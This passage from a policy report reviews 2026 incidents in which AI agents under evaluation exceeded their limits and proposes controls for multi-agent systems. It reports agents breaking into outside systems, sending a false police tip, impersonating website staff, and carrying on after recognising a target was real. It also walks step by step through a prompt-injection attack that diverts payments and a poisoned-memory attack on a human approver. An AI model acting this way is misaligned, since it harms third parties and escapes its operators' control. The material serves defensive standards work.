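| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | Live monitoring | Mostly one; others reused its work |

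Of the seven events, only AISI's began after another organisation had disclosed a similar failure in testing. Before 21 July there was almost nothing to share, because the companies had not noticed their own incidents or, in OpenAI's case, had not understood them. The exception was the PocketOS incident, which was public by May. One lesson from it, that an agent may use any key it can find, also applied to Hugging Face. But few people would have seen a deleted database at a car-rental software company as a warning about laboratory tests.

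The failures at Irregular are the clearest example of a preventable repeat. If Anthropic or Irregular had spotted the first break-in in April, Irregular could have closed the gap before Google's tests in May and spared Anthropic another incident, which a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar dates to June. The letter asks Anthropic, for the second time, whether anyone at either company saw unusual traffic before 23 July.

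AISI had a few days' warning. Its incident began four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests. The broader lesson of OpenAI's first announcement, that a model under test may attack real organisations to finish its task, applied to AISI too. But the announcement described agents breaking out of a sealed environment, and a team whose tests were open to the internet by design could easily have thought it wasn't relevant. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's full technical report, which might have made the relevance clearer, came out on 26 August.

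Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three later events, in October, in which agents in a test involving another outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data. This case is harder to excuse than the earlier ones because OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Google and Meta had all disclosed incidents in testing by then. Those public warnings were evidently not enough to keep test agents away from other people's websites.

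Even so, disclosure changed what other firms did in July. OpenAI went public on 21 July, Anthropic began its search two days later, and Irregular heard from Anthropic on 27 July. Irregular told the other laboratories by the end of the month, and says it had fixed every known problem weeks before Google's confirmation in September. One company's admission exposed failures at others that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. This happened without a formal sharing scheme, although it helped that the companies shared a contractor and that the story was widely reported.

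The lesson spread less well within Anthropic. The July review covered cybersecurity tests, but the process that produced the false police tip belonged to a different kind of test. Anthropic shut that process down only on 28 September, two months after publishing its first findings.

### What the delays measure

Three delays from these cases that often appear together measure different things. In Philadelphia, 72 days passed between the false tip and its discovery. In Australia, 84 days passed between the breach and the email. Google's "about four months" is the time from the break-ins to public confirmation, or between 110 and 140 days, depending on when in May the break-ins occurred.

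The Australian figure also mixes US and Australian dates. According to the documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The delay was 83 days if both dates are in Australian time. The difference hardly matters to the agency, but it is a small example of why incident records need a time zone.

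Most of each delay came before discovery. In Australia, OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it. In Philadelphia, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 9 to report it. A rule requiring companies to report within a day of discovery would have shortened the first delay by about a third and the second by about a tenth.

Google, by contrast, knew by late July but waited about seven weeks to confirm the incidents publicly. The delay probably did little harm to other firms, because Anthropic had already described the open internet connection and the confusion over company names on 30 July. If Google had been the first to find the problem, the same delay could have left every other Irregular customer exposed.

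### What recurred

In most of these cases, the agent met an obstacle before it overstepped. OpenAI's agents concentrated on tasks that no model had solved. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude turned to real systems after having trouble reaching the fictional target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. The Australian agent had just been refused the data it requested. A firm in any industry could test for this by giving its agent a task it cannot complete within the rules and checking whether it stops and reports the problem.

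The instructions had similar gaps. Anthropic set no limits on where Claude could look for its target, AISI did not tell its agents to leave real people alone, and the instructions for the web-browsing test did not mention forms. Better instructions would help, but they are a weak control on their own. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. A newer Anthropic research model and Gemini both stopped when they reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

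OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each concluded that they should have monitored their tests more closely while they ran. OpenAI estimates that the automated review of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The three organisations reached this conclusion separately, after different incidents, which is a good argument for including such monitoring in a common standard. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA call for monitoring.

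### Why the tallies cannot give a rate

Estimates of the number of such incidents vary widely. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. Its wider tally, which adds other documented cases, is "most likely over 80". IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that Manifold Security, which also sells protection for AI systems, had listed 59 public incidents by 30 October. Both companies benefit if the problem looks large, though their counts may still be accurate.

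The totals depend heavily on what counts as one incident. AISI's case can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions, and Anthropic's first disclosure as three incidents or six runs. Together, the same events add 4 to a total that counts incidents and 16 to one that counts runs.

Reported incidents also depend on which companies have searched their records. Anthropic found its July cases because it searched 141,006 runs, and OpenAI found the Australian breach in a review of billions of runs. A company that never searches its records will report nothing. The increase in disclosures after July is partly a result of more searching, so it cannot show that agents were misbehaving more often than in the spring.

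A rate also needs a denominator, which is the number of runs, agents or hours of work in which an incident could have occurred. Nobody has this figure for the industry. Where organizations do give one, the rates differ widely. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's 10 out of 122 come to about 1 in 12. AISI used one difficult exercise, allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and it counted failed attempts as well as successful break-ins. Neither figure is much use for estimating how often a purchasing agent in an office would cause an incident.

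Manifold's list is more informative about the quality of disclosures. Half of the companies' disclosures came 70 days or more after the incident began. Only 24% (about 14 of the 59) fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. For most incidents on the list, another firm would not have learned enough to check whether it had the same weakness.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 65% of responding organisations reported an incident involving AI agents in the previous year. Organisations that had a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. The figure also depends on what each respondent considered an incident and had managed to detect. It doesn't measure frequency or severity, since a firm whose only agent once sent an email to the wrong customer counts the same as a firm whose agents broke into fifty companies.

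## What a common standard for multi-agent systems would require

Many of the incidents of 2026 involved a safeguard that nobody had tested or that was missing, such as a block on internet access. A common standard would list these safeguards and explain how an outsider can check them. Governments and industry bodies have published several lists for AI agents since late 2025, and ten controls cover most of what they recommend for groups of agents. The filter order is a good test of these controls because the thief never has to break into the factory's systems.

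### The filter order without controls

Suppose the firms connected their agents in a hurry. The factory's agents all log in with one employee's password. The payment agent's key to the factory's bank account never expires and works for any payment up to 10,000 dollars. In the planted text, the thief tells the sales agent that the supplier has changed banks and that buyers should pay any other open invoices at the same time.

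1. The sales agent reads the text and adds the new account number and the request to its offer of 200 filters for 5,600 dollars.
2. The purchasing agent sees that the offer comes from the real supplier and accepts it. It also finds an unpaid invoice from the same supplier for 4,100 dollars.
3. The finance department sees a request for 5,600 dollars, which is within budget, and issues an approval number. The request doesn't show the bank account.
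4. The purchasing agent tells the payment agent to pay both sums and attaches the approval number.
5. The payment agent's key is valid and each payment is under its limit, so the thief receives 9,700 dollars.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand describe a similar failure in their guidance on agents. In their scenario, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything.

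### Identity, permissions and delegation

If the factory's agents share a password, the bank's records show only that the employee paid. Giving each agent its own identity makes it possible to tell which one acted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, listing all agents in a registry and refusing access to unlisted agents. An assessor can compare the registry with the agents that are running.

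Many firms are far from this. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, and that firms often leave fixed keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds a fixed key can use it, because the key doesn't prove who is using it. But even a perfect identity system would not have stopped the thief, because an agent that has been deceived can still correctly prove its identity.

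Narrow, short-lived permissions limit what a deceived agent can do. If the payment agent has one payment to make today, its key should allow one payment and expire tonight. An assessor can test this by trying the key on a second payment or the next morning. The firm also has to check permissions each time an agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a customer-support agent whose permissions were checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling add-on can use sensitive account functions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

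Firms will find it hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how a firm can set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable, but leaves the question open. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting each permission only when a task requires it and revoking it immediately afterwards. It warns that this would make agents less useful for recurring jobs, and doing such jobs is one of their main benefits.

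For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked priorities for AI security by importance. They placed incident sharing second and permission frameworks for agents third. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the company that ran the tests in which Claude and Gemini broke into real systems, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the paper's recommendations.

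When one agent delegates to another, the authority it passes on should stay the same or shrink. Let *A*₀ be the set of actions that the employee authorised, and let *A*₁ to *A*ₙ be the sets of actions that each agent in the chain may perform. The last agent's authority for the task should be the overlap of all these sets:

*A* = *A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

In the invoice attack described earlier, the first agent could only read, while the finance agent could read and pay. Reading was the only permission they shared, so the payment service should have refused to pay. For limits on money and time, the smallest amount and the earliest deadline apply. If finance approves $5,600 until 5 p.m. and the payment agent's own limit is $10,000 until midnight, the agent may spend up to $5,600 until 5 p.m.

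The payment service can only work this out if the request carries a record of who started the task and what each agent passed on. NIST points to emerging specifications that could help. Transaction Tokens would carry the original authorisation along a chain of agents, and Rich Authorization Requests let a system request a specific permission instead of a broad one. An assessor could give the first agent a read-only task containing a planted request for payment, and check that the payment service refuses the payment.

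This control fails if the original authorisation contains the mistake. If finance approves a request that already includes the thief's account number, every agent can stay within its authority and still help pay the thief.

### Messages and the text inside them

Authenticated messages stop a stranger from posing as a known agent. Agents that use the A2A protocol describe themselves in a file called an agent card. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied description, which other agents accept and send privileged instructions. Signed cards and messages would make the copy much easier to detect. Each message also needs a time stamp or serial number, or an attacker could resend a genuine payment order and have it paid twice. An assessor can send an agent an unsigned message, an altered one and an old one, and check that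 it rejects all three.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that neither side can later deny what it sent. Mutual TLS does not achieve this on its own, because it protects the connection but leaves no signed message for a third party to check. If the factory and the supplier disagree about who introduced the new account number, they will need signatures on the messages themselves.

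A valid signature doesn't make the text inside a message safe to follow, so agents also need to separate data from instructions. This is difficult because a language model takes in both as text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers train models to give the operator's rules priority over outside text. Others use filters to detect attacks, or change the appearance of outside text so the model can recognise it. These methods reduce the chance that an attack will succeed but can't eliminate it.

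A stricter design called CaMeL turns the user's command into a small program, and the software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from. For the filter order, the program might get an offer, get approval and pay the supplier. The planted text could not add a step that pays other invoices. The factory could also add a rule that forbids payments to any account number that arrived in a message.

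The factory would need that rule because an account number is data, and keeping data apart from instructions doesn't make the data true. By the time the thief's text reaches the factory, its most damaging part is a false account number in the field where the true one should be.

This control is easy to test badly. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* turns a well-known list of agent risks into 41 controls and adds automatic checks for one of Anthropic's agent products. One check looks for a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to treat outside text as untrusted, which proves only that the sentence is there. Another has an automated attacker try to push the agent outside its intended use, which gives much better evidence that the control works.

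### Isolation, limits and human approval

Isolation means that an agent can reach only approved systems. An assessor can test this from inside the agent's machine, as the failures at Irregular showed. A purchasing agent is harder to isolate than a test agent because it has to talk to suppliers. The factory can still separate it from the agents that run payroll, so that a thief who deceives one doesn't gain access to the others. Agents also have to be isolated from each other, which OpenAI's test agents were not, because they shared a message board.

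A firm's spending limit caps only its own losses. Suppose the supplier has 40 customers, and each lets its payment agent spend up to 6,000 dollars a day. If each customer orders 5,600 dollars' worth of filters on the same day, the thief collects 224,000 dollars and every firm stays within its limit. Only the supplier or the thief's bank is likely to see the pattern.

Human approval can stop a payment that every agent has accepted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. But people get tired of approving requests. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one without thinking. Agents that constantly ask for permission can train people to click "allow" in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum adds that people can't practically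 review every output when many agents work in parallel and influence each other.

An approver can also be misled. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a false entry in an agent's memory corrupts its check of the policy requirements for a supplier payment. The agent reports that the payment is safe, and a finance employee approves it, although it is fraudulent. The approver needs information that the agents can't influence. For example, the approver could call the telephone number in the factory's own records instead of relying on the purchasing agent's summary.

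A firm could test its approvers by occasionally sending them a false request. It could also ask for approval less often. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a job's planned actions in advance.

For decisions of moderate importance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve an action. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent misses one fraudulent request in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they run on the same model and the same requests fool both, they will still miss one in ten. Srinivasan and colleagues found that peer review did not reliably make teams of agents safer, which is another reason for caution.

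### Logs, stopping and responsibility

Investigators need logs that the agent cannot alter. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad access to a firm's files. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, so other software has to record what they do. They also recommend that a person approve any request to delete a log. An assessor can test these controls by asking the agent to delete its log.

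Even an unaltered log may be hard to use. The agencies warn that long chains of reasoning produce very large, repetitive logs. In the filter order, the relevant records are also spread across three firms.

A firm also needs a way to stop a whole group of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) later listed mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents among possible safeguards. Stopping a group is harder than stopping one agent, because agents can start helper agents that operators don't know about. Short-lived keys are a useful backup. If every key expires after 15 minutes, an agent that misses the order to stop loses its access within that time. A firm can test its ability to stop a group in a drill by starting a job, giving the order to stop and counting what is still running.

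Stopping agents can cause problems of its own. If the factory halts its agents after they have paid but before they have recorded the order, they may pay again when they restart. Automatic shutdowns can also turn a false alarm into an outage. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a security agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents trust its alert and shut down the firm's services.

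Finally, someone has to be responsible for the system's safety. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want firms' policies to state who is legally accountable and who owns the risks. An assessor can ask for the responsible person's name and check that they have the authority to stop the payment agent at night. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the safety lead was an agent. Such an agent can make a team safer, but it can't compensate the factory or answer to a court.

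Responsibility is harder to assign between firms. The factory, the supplier and the payment company can each name someone responsible for its own agents without anyone being responsible for how the three work together. Their contracts would need to specify who confirms a change of bank details and who bears the loss if nobody does.

### The filter order with controls

Now suppose the factory has all ten controls, but the supplier has only an agent identity and signed messages. The thief plants the same text.

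1. The sales agent follows the planted text and sends a signed offer with the false account number and the request to settle other invoices.
2. The purchasing agent confirms that the signature is valid. Its authority covers one order of up to 6,000 dollars, so it can't act on the request to pay other invoices.
3. Finance approves one payment of 5,600 dollars, to be made by 5 p.m. to the account in the factory's list of suppliers. The purchasing agent can read this list but can't change it.
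4. The purchasing agent passes on the account number from the offer. The payment service compares it with the approval, finds that the two don't match and refuses to pay.
5. An employee calls the supplier on the number in the factory's records and learns that the supplier has not changed banks.
6. The person responsible for the factory's agents blocks messages from the sales agent and warns the supplier, which searches its documents for the planted text.

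The thief got nothing, the filters arrived late, and the factory had a near miss to report. Narrow authority protected the 4,100 dollars for the old invoice. The 5,600 dollars were safe because the approval named an account from a source the agents couldn't change. Signed messages and distinct identities alone would not have stopped either payment, but they helped the factory trace the problem to the supplier's agent.

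The thief's next target would probably be the list of suppliers. If an employee acts on a planted message and updates the list, the payment service will approve the false account. The factory therefore has to make the same telephone call before it changes any bank details.

### What the published lists ask for

The most widely used list of agent risks is OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025). OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, developed it with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The table compares it with three other documents. The OWASP entries rely on LatticeFlow's version of the controls and Sotiropoulos's summary of the main mitigations.

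| Control | OWASP | Frontier Model Forum | Booth and colleagues (NIST) | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Only for groups of agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct identity | Yes | Open question | Open question | Yes | No |
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Yes | Narrow: yes; short-lived: open question | Open question | Yes | No |
| Delegation that can't add authority | Partly | No | Open question | Partly | Yes |
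| Authenticated messages between agents | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data kept apart from instructions | Yes | Yes | Open question | Yes | No |
| Isolation and limits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Human approval | Yes | Yes, with doubts | Open question | Yes | No |
| Logs that agents can't alter | Yes | Logs only | Open question | Yes | No |
| A way to stop the whole group | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
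| A named responsible party | Not a main mitigation | Divided by role | Partly | Yes | No |

The documents overlap most on controls that a single agent also needs, such as narrow permissions, isolation and human approval. They cover the three controls that apply only to groups of agents in much less detail. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published its own guidance, *The Future of Agentic Security*, in March 2026. The Frontier Model Forum cites it as part of the same effort to develop shared practices.

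The evidence for the group controls is also thinner. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten risks, but none for insecure communication between agents or cascading failures, the two risks that most clearly involve several agents. LatticeFlow has no automatic check for any of its four controls on communication between agents, so an assessor who used only its automatic checks could pass a group of agents without testing any messages between them.

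NIST's paper has so far produced more questions than requirements. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback, according to its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project focuses on agents inside a firm and initially leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore help the factory manage its own purchasing agent, but might not help it deal with a new supplier's sales agent.

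Protocols can build some controls into every connection. MCP uses OAuth, an established standard for giving software limited access without sharing a password. According to Auth0, which sells identity software, an earlier MCP update prevents access tokens from being used with services they weren't issued for. A tool that receives the purchasing agent's token therefore can't use it to enter the finance system.

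The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project released a new version on 28 July 2026 with stronger authorisation rules. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* says that authorisation responses now identify the server that issued them, so an agent can check that it is dealing with the right one. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, says that the changes refine existing methods and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. The changes make it harder to steal or misuse access, but the factory can't use them to check whether a bank account belongs to its supplier.

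For A2A, the main question is whether firms use the available protections. Sotiropoulos describes agent cards and registries as well supported in standards but weakly implemented. A common standard could help by requiring firms to sign their agent cards and reject unsigned ones.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines points at which agent software must let a firm inspect and control what an agent does. It also lets firms write safety rules that work in different agent frameworks. A firm that has lost money could publish a rule against paying unconfirmed accounts, and others could install it without rewriting it for their own software. They would still have to connect the rule to their own supplier lists.

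### What the lists leave open

None of these controls fully prevents prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum says that research on defences is still maturing and advises against relying on detection alone. If a filter catches 99% of planted instructions and an attacker makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A standard therefore has to assume that some agents will follow planted instructions, and limit what those agents can do.

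A group can also be unsafe even when each agent passes its own check. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposed rule that no agent should have access to private data, read untrusted content and communicate with outsiders all at once, because an agent that can do all three can be tricked into leaking the data. The supplier's sales agent breaks this rule because it knows the lowest acceptable price, reads outside documents and writes to buyers.

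Suppose the supplier splits the job between three agents, one for each ability, so that each agent satisfies the rule. If the agents exchange messages freely, an instruction planted in a document can still lead the first to ask the second for the lowest price and the third to send it to a buyer. The group still has all three abilities, so an assessor would have to apply the rule to the group and check what its members can send each other.

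The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that checking components one by one is not enough. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that examines how the parts of a system control each other. An analyst starts with the loss to prevent, which here is money reaching a stranger, and maps who can order a payment and what information each party has. The analyst then looks for situations where a normal action would be dangerous, such as paying an approved invoice when nobody has confirmed the account. For the filter order, the map would show that the payment agent has no way to get this confirmation, which the telephone call would provide.

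This kind of analysis is harder when agents choose their own tools and partners while they run, because the map keeps changing. In the filter order, no firm could see the whole map even if it stayed the same. The factory doesn't know which documents the supplier's agent reads, and the supplier doesn't know how the factory approves payments.

Test results can also be unreliable. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that small changes in wording can change the outcome. A firm that passes an assessment may have to repeat it whenever it changes its model, tools or partners.

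Given these gaps, the agencies advise firms to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. A standard that followed this advice strictly would probably let the purchasing agent compare prices but leave payment to a person.

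## How standards are written, adopted and checked

A control such as the telephone call will reach firms that have lost nothing only if someone writes it into a standard and firms have a reason to follow it. A standard usually goes through seven stages: proposal, drafting, public comment, consensus, publication, test methods and revision. NIST does much of this work for AI agents in the United States, and its progress gives some idea of how long a lesson takes to become a requirement.

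### From proposal to revision

A standards body first needs to know that a problem is common and that experts understand it well enough to write a rule. For agent security, the first step was NIST's January 2026 call for evidence, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). More than 930 organisations and individuals responded, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help firms share information and promote standards.

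Interested parties then write a draft. The people who know most about payment agents usually work for companies that sell or use them, so they stand to gain or lose from the wording. A company that sells account-checking software, for example, would like a rule that only its software satisfies. Public comment partly remedies this and also catches mistakes. A bank might point out that the phone call is useless if the thief has already changed the supplier's number in the factory's records.

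Private standards bodies publish a text only after reaching consensus, which usually means broad but not necessarily unanimous agreement after members have dealt with each other's objections. NIST describes the process as rigorous and sometimes lengthy. In March 2025 it began testing a shortcut called a "zero draft", in which NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, collects comments along the way, and gives an advanced draft to a standards body.

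Even with this shortcut, the first zero draft did not come out until July 2026, sixteen months after the pilot began, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates private standards work in the US. The draft covers the documentation that AI developers publish, not agents, and a standards body still has to take it through its own consensus process.

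A published rule also needs a test method. To check the rule "agents must not pay unconfirmed accounts", one assessor might read the factory's payment policy, while another might send the purchasing agent an offer with a changed account number. NIST is writing a second zero draft, on how to test and evaluate AI. It published an outline and asked for comments by September 2025 (NIST, 2025), but the draft had not appeared when the documentation draft came out more than ten months later.

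Finally, standards go out of date. NIST puts the year in the title of its catalogue of attacks on AI systems so that nobody mistakes an old edition for the current one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft of the 2026 edition, came out on 9 November and is meant to give other standards a common vocabulary. NIST also plans to rework its guide to incident response, last revised in 2025. Participants at the workshop behind that plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk.

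### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, with three parts:

1. Help industry develop standards for agents, and strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Support open-source protocols for agents, which a community of developers writes and maintains.
3. Carry out research on agent security and identity.

The three parts would affect the filter factory in different ways. A standard helps only if the factory or one of its customers decides to use it. A protocol change can arrive in a software update, without anyone at the factory reading a standard, but it can fix only what a protocol controls. The research part includes identity checks between agents and security evaluations, which NIST (2026) says will inform protocol design and help consumers compare products. The factory could use such a comparison to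 choose between two payment agents, even if neither vendor had adopted a standard.

NIST's work on agent identity has moved fastest. Its February 2026 concept paper led to ten design principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that demonstrations in business and consumer settings will come next, followed by a practice guide with example set-ups that NIST has built from commercial products. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. A firm that wanted to comply today would have to build some of the missing parts itself.

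### The promised overlay for multi-agent systems

The text that would matter most to groups of agents is at an earlier stage. In August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper for a series of control overlays, which are tailored selections from its main catalogue of security controls. Multi-agent systems were among the planned subjects. NIST also opened a Slack channel where anyone could comment and contribute to the drafting.

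By early December 2026, more than fifteen months later, NIST's project page still listed no draft of the multi-agent overlay and no date for one. The only overlay with even an annotated outline, published in January 2026, was the one for predictive AI, which covers systems that screen job applicants or assess loans. The page's most recent update, on 20 October, changed the project's name.

NIST has not explained the order on the page. One possible reason is that few organisations used groups of agents when the project began. Digital Health Insights' summary of the concept paper says that multi-agent systems are in the early stages of adoption and that their use is likely to grow. It adds that every overlay will assume an organisation already has ordinary security controls. The factory whose agents all shared one employee's password would have to fix that first, and it can do so without waiting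 for NIST.

NIST can publish more quickly when it doesn't need a wide consensus. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) came out in mid-October, about twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, although the agencies may have started work before the disclosure. It contains ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to public reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to firms that deploy them, so the document is less useful to purchasing departments than to laboratories.

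### How a voluntary text gains force

NIST is not a regulator, so its guidance has practical effect only if others adopt or enforce it. US federal agencies already have to apply NIST's catalogue of controls to their own systems, and they could easily add a finished overlay to their purchasing requirements for suppliers. Bank examiners can also ask why a bank ignored well-known guidance without needing a new law. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advised financial institutions to take part early because the agent standards may influence both procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

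Private contracts can do the same. Payment card companies require shops to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, through the contracts that let shops accept cards. The factory could refuse to buy from any supplier whose sales agent doesn't meet an agreed standard, though a small factory may not have enough bargaining power to insist on this.

Insurers can charge less to firms that have a control, but the discount may be small. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of losing $9,700 to a diverted payment. Its expected loss is $194 a year, so a control that halves the risk is worth a discount of about $97, which might not cover the time employees spend on the telephone.

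The insurer has a stronger reason to care about shared flaws. If it covers 100 such firms and one flaw hits them all, it must pay $970,000 in a single year. It could reasonably offer a larger discount to firms that avoid the shared flaw, or limit how many firms with the same software it will insure. It would need loss data to set either figure well, and nobody has that data for agents yet.

Audits and certificates save customers from checking every supplier themselves. The UK government, for example, requires a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts. The value of a certificate depends on what the assessor tested and who paid them.

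Legislators can also refer to standards in a law instead of writing the technical details themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest AI developers to publish how they take national, international and industry standards into account in their safety plans. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the act will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad. If the standards a law refers to are vague or unfinished, though, companies can satisfy the law without changing much.

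### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers. Each company monitors and controls its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

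The Accord itself had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls, including ones that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

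The auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards, which is a little awkward. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The signatories also have no common auditor or test method, although they have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until they set those standards, two companies could both pass their audits even if only one had tested whether its agents could reach the internet.

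Even so, the Accord could prevent some similar incidents. The incidents at Hugging Face and in Irregular's tests both involved unexpected access to other people's systems, and an outside auditor might have asked about the connection that both Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood. The Accord doesn't cover firms that only use agents, like the factory and its supplier, so they benefit only if the models they buy become safer.

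### A self-regulator for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI ("frontier" AI means the most advanced models). They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that a US organisation test the most powerful systems before release.

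The Chinese-language account *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the most detail on the body's planned work. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors would address a weakness in the Accord, since they could at least share a method. The companies have not decided whether the body should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with NIST's centre for AI.

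The new body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Most US brokers have to join FINRA by law, a government agency oversees it, and a broker it expels can lose its business. But no law would require an AI company to join the new body, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders have not set out the body's enforcement powers. A company that disliked a ruling could leave, unless its customers or insurers insisted on membership.

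The founders originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

### The argument over early rules

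Trade groups warned NIST in March 2026 against moving too fast. TechNet, which represents technology companies, said that rigid or premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knew which worked best. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for voluntary guidance that did not favour any technology, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

They have a point about some controls. If a law had required every firm to warn its agents in writing about malicious instructions, firms could have complied and still been vulnerable to the *AgentWorm* attack. Firms would also have had less reason to spend money on isolation, which worked far better.

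Supporters of earlier standards reply that waiting leaves each firm to learn alone. The trade groups wrote before the summer's disclosures, which exposed weak monitoring at several organisations. In its March comments to NIST, BSA, a software industry group, had recommended monitoring agents in real time, listing every agent's permissions and checking where an agent's code comes from. The industry therefore already agreed on some measures before the incidents that showed the need for them.

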